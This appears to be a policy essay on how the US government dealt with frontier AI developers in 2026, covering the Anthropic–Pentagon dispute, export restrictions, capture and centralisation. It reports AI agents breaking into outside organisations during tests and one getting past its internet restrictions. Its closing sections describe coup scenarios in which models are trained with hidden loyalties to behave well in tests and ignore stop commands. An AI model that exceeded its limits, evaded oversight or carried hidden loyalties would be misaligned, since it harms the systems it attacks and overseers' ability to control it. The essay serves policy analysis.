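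The evidence that Claude might fail in combat looks weak. The best-documented refusals happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) makes a similar criticism and adds that the court found it sufficient that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates, even though the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after installing it.

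Joel Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the Pentagon in the Washington case, offers a better defence of its position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026). He argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty an army faces when a supplier it depends on reserves control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason to buy from someone else, but a weaker reason to call the supplier a security risk.

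The D.C. Circuit's reading affects every frontier developer, because they all train their models to refuse some requests. If such training counts as manipulation, a defence secretary could threaten any of them with designation during a contract negotiation. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* suggests that the ruling may turn a law associated with hostile suppliers into one that officials can use against American companies whose restrictions hinder them. The threat works only on companies that want defence business, and it can't make a developer train a model or stop it from releasing one.

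On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November. In the meantime, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it. Lin's permanent injunction blocks the wider bans, so contractors can use Claude in their work for other customers.

The dispute has hurt Anthropic less than it feared, largely because of the courts. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence-related customers, and several billion dollars in 2026. More than 100 business customers had contacted it, worried about the consequences of being associated with it. But a judge suspended most of the punishment within four weeks, so Anthropic's record share sale in November doesn't prove that a developer can ignore a determined government.

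### The June order and Fable 5

In June the administration seemed to be moving away from formal control. After withdrawing a draft executive order on frontier models in late May, it issued a slightly modified version that set up voluntary 30-day early access instead of licensing. Officials use classified tests, and the order includes confidentiality protections. The Cairo Review describes this arrangement as state access without formal state control. Officials were nervous even about voluntary access. The Commerce Department published a page announcing that Google, Microsoft and xAI had joined OpenAI and Anthropic in letting a federal centre evaluate their models, but soon removed it.

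The order doesn't say what happens if officials dislike what they find. That question came up the same month, when the government restricted Fable 5, Anthropic's public version of Mythos 5, over a suspected "jailbreak", a way to get around its safeguards. Anthropic replied that the problem was limited and didn't justify broad restrictions.

Amazon's cloud division, which apparently gave the warning, sells access to Claude, so it was well placed to notice a problem. Amazon's stake in Anthropic gave it a financial reason to keep quiet, but it also sells competing models. The Cairo Review argues that several agencies took part in the decision, probably including the National Security Agency. It says classified intelligence may have shown Chinese access to Mythos's capabilities, but that this is unlikely to have been the main reason for the decision.

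The Commerce Department lifted its export restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after about 18 days. The department's evidence is still secret or disputed, so outsiders can't tell whether it prevented a serious attack or overreacted to a minor flaw.

Export controls are also hard to challenge in court, which is an advantage for officials. The department's powers come mainly from a 2018 law, and Congress exempted most decisions under that law from the Administrative Procedure Act. Anthropic relied on that Act in California to argue that the Pentagon's decision was arbitrary. A company could still claim that an export restriction violated the Constitution, but it might win too late. In March, Anthropic waited 17 days after asking for emergency relief to get a preliminary injunction, and the court then delayed the order for another seven (Lin, 2026). On that timetable, the restriction on Fable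 5 would have ended before a court could stop it.

For those 18 days the government controlled the release of two frontier models without a vote in Congress or a published rule. This is the best evidence so far that officials can control a developer's most important decisions without owning any of the company. The evidence is limited, because the government gained no lasting right to approve releases.

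The Cairo Review suggests that cloud companies may become "quasi-regulators" of AI. The government might not have acted if Amazon hadn't raised the alarm. One episode, which the public knows about mainly through press reports, is weak support for a general claim, but only a few companies run frontier models on a large scale, and officials who don't understand a model will probably listen to them.

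### The summer's break-ins

In July, agents built by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 agents had taken part. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, the earliest in April.

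Then, on 1 September, OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyber capabilities, the highest in its safety framework. Two days later it began giving the model to selected customers, but limited its full cyber abilities to a small group of testers. No official publicly tried to stop the release. The government had restricted Fable 5 over a reported flaw in its safeguards, but it apparently let OpenAI decide how to release a model the company had rated Critical.

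The main federal response came on 29 September, when Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it has no legal force. The same day, according to the Associated Press, he vowed never to "stifle" AI.

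The next day an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, confirmed to Reuters that it was investigating the leading developers. Axios reported that the investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, so it may not have been a response to the break-ins. The FTC could matter more than the accord because it can punish companies for deceiving the public. A developer that signed the accord and then ignored it might face a case for breaking its promise, even though the accord was voluntary.

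In October Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force". Choosing an intelligence chief suggests that the White House sees advanced AI as a security problem as well as an industrial one, but the title alone doesn't give him power over training runs. In November the press also reported a list of "national champions". Governments normally use that phrase for private companies they favour over competitors, so it suggests support for private developers more than a plan to replace them.

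A reported jailbreak led to a shutdown, while actual break-ins led to a voluntary agreement. One explanation is that the government's strongest tools apply to products. Export law lets officials stop a company from offering a model to foreigners, but the break-ins happened while developers were testing models internally, before or apart from any sale. Criminal law doesn't fit well either, because the main federal law against hacking requires intent, and it is unclear whose intent would count when an agent breaks into a company without being told to.

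Politics is another possible explanation, since Anthropic had been fighting with the administration since February and OpenAI had not. The public evidence doesn't show which explanation matters more. Congress could fix a problem with the tools by passing a law on internal testing, but if the problem is politics, a new law would give officials another power to use selectively.

A company stopped more work than the government did. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September, after another agent got past its internet restrictions. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. Even then, the government did not publicly order a halt of its own.

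### How the four views did

The Cairo Review lists four triggers for heavier state control, and at least two of them clearly or arguably happened during the year.

| Trigger | What happened in 2026 | What the government did |
|---|---|---|
| A model crosses a recognised danger threshold | Clearly met: Anthropic held Mythos back from the public, and OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" | Sought access to Mythos; did not publicly block Astra |
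| Officials lose sight of what developers are doing | Arguably met: agents broke into outside systems during private tests | Signed a voluntary accord |
| The military comes to depend on frontier models | Partly met: the Pentagon gave itself six months to remove Claude | Switched to other suppliers |
| A geopolitical shock | No clear case | None needed |

None of this led to a takeover. The government threatened once to use the Defense Production Act but didn't follow through. No developer merged with another or came under government direction. Aschenbrenner can reply that he expects a long period of inaction followed by a sudden change, and that nothing in 2026 frightened officials enough. That reply is fair until his deadline at the end of 2028, but if hundreds of agents attacking a company wasn't enough, his forecast requires something considerably worse to happen by then.

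Some small signs support his view. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn refers to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for artificial superintelligence. The Cairo Review treats this as early contingency planning, which seems right. In a few years, Clayton's appointment could also look like the start of something larger.

The view that the state will control AI developers without owning them fits the events of 2026 best, but not perfectly. Cheng and Katzke expect controls to accumulate, but most of that year's controls didn't last. Commerce lifted its restriction, the June order rejected licensing, and a judge threw out the broadest bans. The supply-chain designation was also a strange kind of control, because the government dropped a supplier and Anthropic still kept both of its red lines.

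The influence the government has gained over developers is mostly informal. Every developer now knows that the Commerce Department can take a model off the market within days, and executives reportedly expect to show officials their models early whatever the order says. Whether this counts as soft nationalization depends on how long it lasts. An understanding between executives and one administration could end with the next election, whereas a licensing law would probably survive it.

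Some people want private firms to build AI under public rules. Private firms are building it, but the government hasn't imposed those rules. The June order and the accord covered several developers, but neither forced any of them to do anything. The two measures that seriously hurt a developer both applied to Anthropic. This suggests that governments won't make general rules merely because the technology has become dangerous, though it doesn't refute the case for such rules, which is mainly about what governments should do. Lin's ruling gives that case some support by showing that a court can protect a private developer from at least some arbitrary treatment.

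Nobody used shares, or a demand for shares, to settle these disputes over military use, a release and a break-in, although officials were discussing government stakes in AI companies during the same months. Public directors might have learned about the risky tests sooner, but OpenAI's own staff took about a week to discover what its agents had done.

All of these examples come from one year and one administration, and both forceful measures hit a company the president had called "Radical Left". With a different president or a different head of the company, the Pentagon might have ended the dispute by quietly changing suppliers. The export powers are less likely to depend on personalities. Any future president will have them, along with an example of how quickly they work.

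## Developers' incentives and capture

Developers also saw how quickly the Commerce Department could act, and they can respond before any official uses those powers again. If an executive expects the government to take over or restrict her company once its models become dangerous enough, she has a reason to hide how dangerous they are and to befriend officials in Washington beforehand.

### The price of honesty

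A simple model with made-up numbers illustrates how fear of a government takeover could lead a company to hide a dangerous discovery.

Let *V* be what a company is worth to its owners if the government leaves it alone, *p* the chance of a takeover, and *c* the share of *V* that the owners would get as compensation. The owners keep *V* with probability 1 − *p* and receive *cV* with probability *p*, so the company's expected value is *V*(1 − *p*(1 − *c*)).

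Suppose *V* is 100, *c* is 0.25 and *p* is 0.2. The company is worth 100 × (1 − 0.2 × 0.75), or 85. Then its researchers find that a new model can help someone design a virus. If they report this, alarmed officials become more likely to step in, so *p* rises to 0.4 and the company's value falls to 70. The report costs the owners 15, even though the company's staff, customers and model haven't changed.

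The government could fine companies that conceal such things. If it catches half of them, staying quiet is worth 85 minus half the fine, so the fine has to exceed 30 before honesty pays. (This assumes that a company pays the fine and nothing else happens. If catching it also led officials to raise *p* to 0.4, any fine above 15 would be enough.)

Real fines are far smaller than this. The maximum under California's SB 53 is $1 million per violation, while 30% of Anthropic's value at its share sale is $450 billion. The gap remains large under modest assumptions. If a report raised the chance of a takeover by one percentage point, Anthropic's owners would lose about $11 billion by making it, and the fine would have to be about twice that.

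With full compensation, the company is worth 100 whatever *p* is, and the owners have no financial motive to hide anything. The Fifth Amendment should make *c* fairly high for an outright seizure, but an export restriction that permanently cost a company a tenth of its value would probably come with no compensation. Owners therefore have the most reason, per dollar lost, to fear the controls that governments are most likely to use.

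Compensation also goes to owners, who don't necessarily decide what to report. Paying Anthropic's founders for their shares wouldn't make up for losing control of something they consider their life's work, so even full compensation could leave them with just as much reason to keep quiet.

An executive can avoid learning about a model's dangers instead of lying about them. A company that never tests whether its model can design viruses has nothing to report, so a fine for concealment wouldn't apply.

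The threat of a takeover can also change what a company builds. Suppose a project costs 100 and would be worth 110 in private hands. If the probability of a takeover, *p*, is 0.2 and the government would pay owners a share, *c*, of 0.25 of the project's value, the project is worth only 93.5 to them, so they won't fund it. They would prefer projects that make money before a takeover, which encourages the company to rush when it ought to take its time.

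Silence may also raise the chance of a takeover, though the model assumes that only honesty does. An employee could leak the secret, or the hidden capability could cause a disaster, and officials who learned that a company had deceived them would trust it less than one that had warned them. The Cairo Review counts officials losing track of what developers are doing as a trigger for heavier control. Executives who believe that concealment leads to heavier control have a selfish reason to report. Whether they believe it depends on how the government treats the first few companies that come forward.

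### Reasons to invite the government in

Some companies need the government's business. Mint reported that SpaceX, which now owns xAI, told investors that good relationships with US agencies are critical to the company. A developer might also want officials to keep rivals from getting chips or to let it buy those rivals. Bostrom includes both measures in the single-company version of his proposal.

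Developers' need for electricity gives them another reason to want good relations with the federal government. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that public attitudes to data centres could affect its access to power and water, according to NDTV Profit. In November, 43 cities voted to restrict data centres, NDTV Profit reported in *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. The federal government can offer sites on its own land and speed up permits, and a company that local voters dislike will value that help.

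A developer may also hope that the government will bail it out. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested a federal "backstop" for the borrowing that pays for chips, then withdrew the remark after an outcry. Almost a year later, House progressives introduced a resolution against bailing out AI companies, according to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026), although nobody had formally proposed a bailout.

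Anthropic doesn't look close to needing a bailout. It has debts of $6.2 billion and plans to spend $70 billion on computing in the next 12 months, according to AP's *Anthropic shares open for trading at $111.50*, but it had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments even before it sold shares to the public. Its need for insurance may be harder to meet. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a warning that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Nuclear power companies had the same problem until 1957, when Congress limited their liability and promised public money for damage beyond what private insurers would cover.

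Close ties to the government also have a downside in the model. If they doubled the chance of a takeover from 0.2 to 0.4, they would have to raise *V* from 100 to more than 121 for the owners to benefit. A profitable company with few government customers should usually avoid close ties, while one that is running out of money or electricity has much more to gain from them.

### What developers have done

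OpenAI's offer to give the government 5% of its shares is easy to explain in these terms. CNBC, quoted in Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026), described it as an attempt to defuse political pressure. With the same numbers as before, giving away 5% of the company leaves the existing owners better off if it cuts the chance of a takeover from 20% to below about 14%. OpenAI wouldn't fall behind its rivals, since Altman proposed that they do the same.

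Techdirt's Mike Masnick sees the offer as a payment to stop Trump from attacking the company. Whether it is a gift or a payment made under threat matters a lot legally, but the amount is the same for the owners either way.

In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI was pushing for mandatory national safety rules. A company might do that because it sincerely worries about its own models, because it wants one federal law instead of 50 state ones, or because it can afford to comply when its smaller rivals can't. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had meanwhile given millions of dollars to a political group that wants light federal regulation. We can infer little about OpenAI's motives from its call for rules until we know how strict the rules would be and whether they would replace stricter ones.

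Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms is much harder to fit into the model. By refusing, the company risked far more than the contract was worth and gave officials a reason to use harsher measures. An executive who cared only about expected value would probably have given in. Either Anthropic's leaders cared about the two restrictions for their own sake, or they thought that giving in would hurt the company more, by driving away staff and customers. The leaders may well have had both motives, which are hard to separate.

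At the November listing, Amodei said, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure", and promised to take as long as necessary to make new models safe, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. But thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, takes the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will slow down only if the whole industry does, and that it expects to lose to its rivals unless its models take over much of the work of improving themselves. Anthropic has resisted political pressure at considerable risk, but it hasn't yet shown that it would also resist competitive pressure.

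Developers have also reported some dangerous capabilities openly, as Anthropic did with Mythos and OpenAI with Astra, which is evidence against the simple claim that developers conceal what they find. But those reports were about hacking skills, which attract customers as well as regulators. Developers have no such commercial reason to report that a model can help with bioweapons. We also don't know how many discoveries companies have kept to themselves.

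### What a prospectus can tell us

A company selling shares to the public has a strong incentive to mention government risk, because investors can sue over important risks it left out. Anthropic's IPO filing devotes about 94 of its roughly 300 pages to risks of all kinds. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the company's warning that officials might investigate it, apply rules to it selectively, or treat it worse in contracts and in visa decisions for its staff. The company also warned that export controls could return and that its deals with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Broadcom could attract competition regulators. It still expects to continue its political advocacy.

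The government has a lot of power over AI developers even without any law about AI. For example, a developer in a dispute with the government over a model could lose some of its foreign researchers to visa delays, and no court would connect the delays to the dispute.

Accounts of the prospectus differ on whether it mentions a government takeover. Porcaro thought it might omit that risk, whereas a heading in Nolan's article refers to "possible nationalization". Either way, a list of risks doesn't give probabilities, and lawyers include events that nobody expects to happen.

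The share price isn't enough to work out the probability either, because nobody can observe what investors would have paid if they had been certain the government would stay away. The price they paid implied that Anthropic was worth $1.5 trillion, but they might have paid more otherwise. If they believed the invented numbers above, for instance, they would have valued it at about $1.76 trillion without the threat.

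### How companies capture regulators

Regulatory capture means that a regulator serves the industry it regulates instead of the public. Some economists define it more broadly. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes Ernesto Dal Bó's definition, which covers every way special interests affect what the state does. The narrower definition is more useful here because the broader one would count it as capture when a developer persuades officials to fix a bad rule.

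Control of information is probably the most important way AI developers can capture their regulators. Officials who don't understand a frontier model have to ask the people who built it, and those people have an interest in the answer. *Law Proofing the Future* argues that rapid change and the concentration of resources in a few companies make the problem worse. Companies can withhold what they know. They can also overwhelm a regulator with information, which the legal scholar Wendy Wagner calls "information capture". An agency that receives thousands of pages of technical objections may drop the parts of a rule it can't defend.

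Good evidence from other industries suggests that companies influence the details of rules. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee's *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), cited in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), examined almost 1,700 public comments on more than 30 federal rules. Agencies changed their final rules in response to businesses, but not in any important way in response to other commenters. Businesses had more influence when they submitted a larger share of the comments.

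Staff also move between government and AI developers. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI and later at the US government's AI Safety Institute, and the institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, went on to join Anthropic. Neither move suggests wrongdoing, and an agency that refused to hire from the industry would struggle to find anyone who had trained a large model. But officials who hope to work for a developer may be reluctant to antagonize it.

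Rules that only large companies can meet are a more subtle form of capture. Complying with a law that costs $20 million a year would take less than 0.1% of Anthropic's recent annual revenue of $35 billion, but it could put a startup out of business. Large developers might therefore welcome a strict law. Legislators can prevent this form of capture by exempting small companies, as California did by applying SB 53's main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

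People who study AI policy seem to worry more about weak rules than about strict ones that keep out competitors. Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). The experts were mainly concerned that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals over others. Fifteen said the industry influenced policy by setting the agenda, 13 mentioned advocacy, and 10 mentioned its influence over academics. With so few interviews, the study can identify ways capture might happen but can't estimate how often it does.

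Ball points out that groups other than AI companies might capture an AI regulator. Doctors, lawyers, teachers and media companies could lose business to AI, and they have more practice at lobbying. A central regulator might protect lawyers from competition in the name of safety. This is a fair warning about a regulator that covers every use of AI, but it applies much less to one that only tests frontier models for their ability to help with weapons or cyberattacks, because a bar association has little to gain from such tests.

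### Money in the 2026 election

Two groups with money from the AI industry spent about $117 million between them on the 2026 midterms. The table uses post-election figures from NDTV Profit and details of Leading the Future's donors from HR NEWS.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| What it wants | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Donors from the industry | Greg Brockman and his wife; the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Anthropic; Dario Amodei |
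| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |
| New York's 12th district | $8 million against Alex Bores | $15 million for Bores |

The win rates greatly overstate Leading the Future's success, because it supported many candidates in safe seats. The two groups spent most heavily against each other over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who wrote the state's AI safety law. He lost a Democratic primary in June, even though Public First spent nearly twice as much supporting him as its opponents did against him.

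*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), as summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), puts the total for that race slightly lower, at $21.3 million of the $50.7 million that the two networks spent on primaries. The industry's groups became much more cautious after the primaries. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races, and Leading the Future still had $34 million in the bank.

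Voters had turned against AI. In an NBC exit poll, two-thirds said it would do society more harm than good. Brockman dropped plans to give Leading the Future another $25 million after OpenAI employees protested. The group spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida and came out in favour of state AI regulation anyway.

Still, the election is only modest evidence against capture by campaign money. It is much easier for an industry to stop a federal law than to pass one because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, as Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out. The industry can block those bills with 41 senators who are either friendly to it or afraid of its money, and they can fear money that a group hasn't spent. The industry could also afford far more, since $117 million is less than 0.01% of Anthropic's value.

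Donors aren't always easy to identify. Bot Mutiny reports that Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules. HR NEWS adds that the side calling for tougher AI regulation also has transparency problems.

Anthropic's support for stricter regulation is hard to classify under any theory of capture. The company could be trying to reduce a danger it believes in, or to impose costs on competitors that spend less on safety, and a law might do both. It makes more sense to judge the law by what it requires than by who paid for advertisements about it, though a legislator should be more suspicious of a rule that Anthropic already satisfies than of one that would force it to change.

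### How governments capture companies

A government can also capture the companies it regulates. If a developer depends on officials for contracts, licences or visas, those officials can ask for things that no law requires and expect to get them. They might ask the developer to change how its model answers political questions, or to stop criticising them.

The US government already uses contracts to influence how models behave. In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that were "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. A supplier whose model doesn't comply can lose its contract and have to pay for the model's removal. Like any customer, a government may choose what to buy, and it has good reasons to want accurate answers, but officials decide what counts as neutral. A developer may also find it cheaper to change the model for everyone than to maintain a separate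 version for the government. China makes such demands openly, and its 2023 rules require the output of models offered to its public to uphold "core socialist values".

The government can also use the same power to punish dissent. Lin ruled that the Pentagon had done this to Anthropic, though an appeals court saw only a contract dispute. Fortune reported that when Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington in June to argue against the export restriction on its models, the Department of War used the occasion to announce that it "will no longer be single-threaded to one AI provider". The public evidence doesn't show that the two departments were working together, but to a developer it would have looked as if a dispute with one part of the government had caused it trouble with another.

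The courts offer some protection. In 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously allowed the National Rifle Association to sue a New York official whom it accused of pressing insurers to drop it. Officials may argue with a company, but they may not use their power over its business partners to punish its speech. A company can rely on this only if it has evidence of the threat and is willing to sue. Anthropic had a written memo as evidence and little government revenue to lose. Developers would probably sue least where state capture was most complete, since one that earned half its revenue from the Pentagon would be likely to change its model and say nothing.

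The two kinds of capture can reinforce each other. A company that fears selective enforcement has a reason to hire former officials, donate to political campaigns and offer the government shares. Officials then have reasons to protect it, and a competitor that can't pay for the same protection looks like a safer target for enforcement. Masnick complains that investors who fought the Biden administration's mild AI policies have accepted Trump's demands for shares without protest, and notes that Andreessen received a seat on a Pentagon policy board. This doesn't prove that the investors and the administration made a deal, but neither would need to propose one in a relationship like this.

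### Would public ownership cure capture?

A government-owned developer would have no private shareholders to enrich and no need to finance campaigns. But its managers would still want a bigger budget, and it would still know far more about its models than the agency inspecting them. It would also gain the ability to appeal to the regulator's own boss.

David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro's *When Governments Regulate Governments* (2016) compared how publicly and privately owned facilities complied with two American laws on clean air and safe drinking water. The public facilities broke the law significantly more often and were less likely to be penalized when they did. One reason they suggest is that fines hurt a public agency less, because the agency has no profits to protect and can pass the cost on to taxpayers or customers. In terms of the earlier model, public ownership removes the fear of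 a takeover as a motive for concealment, but it also makes fines a weaker deterrent.

These were mostly local utilities and power plants, which differ from a secret national AI laboratory in many ways. The American nuclear weapons programme is a closer comparison, and its record is worse. For decades the Energy Department and its predecessors largely supervised the safety of their own plants. In 1989 the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency raided one of them, Rocky Flats in Colorado, to investigate environmental crimes. The contractor that ran it, Rockwell, later pleaded guilty and paid $18.5 million. On the civilian side, Congress had abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974, largely because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power.

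Politicians may also want favours from a state-owned company. *Politicians and Banks* (Dinç, 2005) finds that government-owned banks in emerging markets increase their lending in election years compared with private banks. R Street Institute quotes reports from the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, that describe state-owned companies as vulnerable to becoming "conduits for political finance, patronage". R Street chose the passage because it opposes public ownership, but the finding about banks supports the same concern. Influence over an AI system that millions of people consult would be more useful to politicians than influence over lending.

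Norway is the usual counterexample. It had a state-owned company drill for oil, a ministry set policy and a separate body regulate the industry, and this worked well. In *Exporting the "Norwegian Model"* (2011), Mark Thurber and colleagues asked whether other countries should do the same. Among the ten countries they studied, separating the three jobs worked where the state was competent and parties had to compete for power. Some countries without much political competition did well with the jobs combined, though Thurber and his colleagues doubted that this would survive a change of leader.

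The United States has competitive elections and many capable agencies, so a separate regulator for a public AI developer might work there. But it would have two difficulties that Norway's oil regulator didn't. The developer's work would probably be secret, which would keep journalists and most of Congress from noticing if the regulator stopped doing its job. Norway's regulator could also compare the state's oil company with the foreign companies drilling beside it, whereas if the US government had merged all the frontier developers into one, its regulator would have no other developer to ask whether a safety measure was really impossible.

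## One state-led project or several private ones

Merging the frontier developers would end the race between them, but it would also leave a regulator with no other company to learn from. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, who doubt that a merger is inevitable, also examined whether it would be a good idea in a rough research note that Forethought published in 2024 and updated in March 2025. They define centralising as either merging all the Western developers or shutting down all but the leader, and they compare how a single project and several separate ones would affect racing, security and the concentration of power.

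### Racing

Companies that fear being overtaken have a reason to rush and skimp on safety. A single project would remove most of that pressure, although teams inside it might still compete. It would also remove some useful competition. Rival developers look for flaws in each other's models and publish safety research to appear more responsible. They may also build safer products if customers can tell the difference. If the law already made every developer pass the same tests, a single project would have less harmful racing to remove.

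The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Hadshar and Davidson think it depends mainly on the size of the American lead. A country that is far ahead has time to pause when its models approach human level, which is when safety work matters most. Pooling every developer's chips could speed up American development, which might reduce racing later by extending the American lead.

But China might respond by merging its own developers. Suppose the United States is 24 months from AGI, China is 36 months away, and a merger would save the United States four months. If China does nothing, the US lead grows from 12 months to 16. If China's response saves it six months, the lead shrinks to 10, and both countries reach AGI sooner, with less time to prepare. The lead grows only if the merger saves the United States more time than the response saves China.

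The merger might not speed up the United States at all. A government project would probably be more bureaucratic and try fewer ideas than several companies would. China might also try to slow it down, for example by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips come from. (People who think AI is advancing too fast would count a slower American project as an advantage, as long as China didn't use the time to catch up.)

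Even a large lead is useful only if the government is willing to give some of it up to pause. A president who had persuaded Congress to fund a project to beat China would find it awkward to announce, a few months before the project was due to finish, that it had to stop. For this reason, Hadshar and Davidson worry that centralising could make a pause less likely even if it gave the government more time for one.

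### Security

A single project would give thieves fewer networks to attack, and the government could protect it with its best people. With several developers, a spy can target the one with the worst security and, if their models are about equally good, still steal one nearly as good as the best.

But a project that contained everything would be a more valuable target, and Beijing would infer from its existence that Washington considered AGI decisive. The worst attacks might therefore come before the defences were ready.

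A merged project might not be smaller than the combined labs it replaces. Hadshar and Davidson imagine the government replacing three labs of 100 employees each with one project of 1,000 because it wants to beat China. That adds 700 people who could leak something. If each employee has a 0.1% chance of being a spy, the chance of at least one spy rises from about 26% with 300 employees to 63% with 1,000. To get back to 26%, the government would have to vet people well enough to cut each employee's chance of being a spy by about 70%. It might manage that, but a spy who got through would also have more to steal.

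A widely used RAND report ranks the security of model weights from level 1 to level 5. A developer needs level 3 to stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, and level 4 or 5 to stop a determined state. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024), no company had reached level 3 as of September 2024. At the highest levels, staff might have to work in windowless rooms without their phones, tell investigators about their finances and sex lives, and ask permission to attend a conference abroad. Belfield thinks no company would impose these conditions voluntarily unless its competitors did too, because its staff would leave.

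The government could instead require strong security of every developer. Hadshar and Davidson guess that the government could bring between two and five developers up to security level 4, and perhaps level 5. Several projects could be acceptable if each developer is secure enough, even if a single project would be somewhat safer.

They conclude that centralising is more likely to keep weights away from terrorists and weaker states than from China. Better security would stop most thieves, but China has the skill to get past it and would have a stronger motive to try.

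### Power

Hadshar and Davidson are more confident that a merger would concentrate power, though they aren't sure by how much. The merged project would have more chips and researchers than any one developer has now, and fewer outside experts would be able to notice if it misbehaved.

People outside the project would probably also get worse AI. Companies that compete for customers have to sell good models at reasonable prices, but a monopoly could sell the public mediocre ones and keep its best for itself. If future models can do the work of lawyers, engineers and strategists, people without access to them will find it hard to resist people who have it.

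A president could also closely supervise one state-led project, but not five companies. That project could draw on the state's money, intelligence and legal powers. Bostrom's dual veto, in which a company and a government can each refuse to deploy a model, would disappear.

Good design could reduce these dangers. The project might train a model and then let many companies adapt it and sell access, and Congress could forbid the project from lobbying or buying media companies. But competing companies have to sell access to stay in business, whereas a monopoly would do so only because of a policy, which its leaders could change once they were powerful enough.

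### How a small group could seize power

A coup needs soldiers to obey, officials to pass on orders and workers to keep the electricity running, and any of them can refuse. When Soviet hardliners tried to remove Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991, elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed in three days.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this protection. The interview *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power* (Wiblin, 2025) covers three forms such a coup might take. Someone could subvert an existing army, a private group could build its own AI-controlled force, or an elected leader could use AI to dismantle the checks on his power.

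#### Replacing people who might refuse

If drones do the fighting and AI systems do the paperwork, a leader needs far fewer people to cooperate. This would help a head of government most, because he already commands the army. He would only have to make sure that its machines obeyed even his illegal orders.

A company head has no army, so to seize power she would have to either build one, which would take factories that officials could hardly miss, or corrupt the AI models that the armed forces use. The police could arrest her at any time before she succeeded.

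Courts, a legislature and elections restrain a head of government partly because officials and soldiers won't help him ignore them. The generals whom Aschenbrenner trusts to refuse illegal orders are among the people AI could replace, so his argument for a government project is weakest if AI becomes as capable as he predicts. A law requiring military AI to refuse illegal orders would help if someone independent could check that the AI did refuse them.

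#### Hidden loyalties

A developer might train a model to secretly serve one person. The model would behave normally in tests and favour that person only when it mattered, perhaps by giving bad advice to their opponents or ignoring a command to stop. If models help train their successors, they could pass the loyalty on.

This is easier for a company head than for a head of government, because the company head controls the training and might need only a few accomplices. But her own researchers could expose her, and so could auditors, military testers and competitors eager to find a scandal.

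A president who wanted hidden loyalties in a private company's model would need the company's help. In a state project, he could appoint the people who trained the model and classify their work, and he would face no competing American developer with the skill and motive to expose the loyalties. But a close race between private companies also gives a chief executive a good excuse to skip the checks that would reveal a hidden loyalty.

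#### Exclusive access

A group with a much better model than everyone else could use it to plan, hack and design weapons, as if it employed thousands of experts whom nobody else could hire. A company could get this advantage by using a new model internally for months before selling it. But the company would lose money by waiting, and a competitor might release an equally good model, so the advantage would usually be temporary unless the company's models improved themselves very quickly.

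A more respectable way for a head of government to get exclusive access to a model would be to declare it too dangerous to release, which might be true. Anthropic and OpenAI had good reasons to limit their best hacking tools to selected users in 2026, but a restriction that keeps a model from criminals can also keep it from Congress, the courts and the opposition. Officials could reduce this danger by giving auditors and the other branches of government secure access to the same model.

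A company head is therefore better placed to give AI models hidden loyalties, while a head of government has readier access to force and secrecy. As long as they lead separate organisations, each has some ability to stop the other. They could still conspire, but a state project would bring together the head of government and the people who train the models from the start.

### The case for one project

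The best argument for centralising is that a single failure might be enough to cause a disaster. Suppose five developers each have a 5% chance of losing control of a dangerous model, and that these risks are independent. The chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. A single project with a 20% chance of failing, four times that of each developer, would still be safer than the five together.

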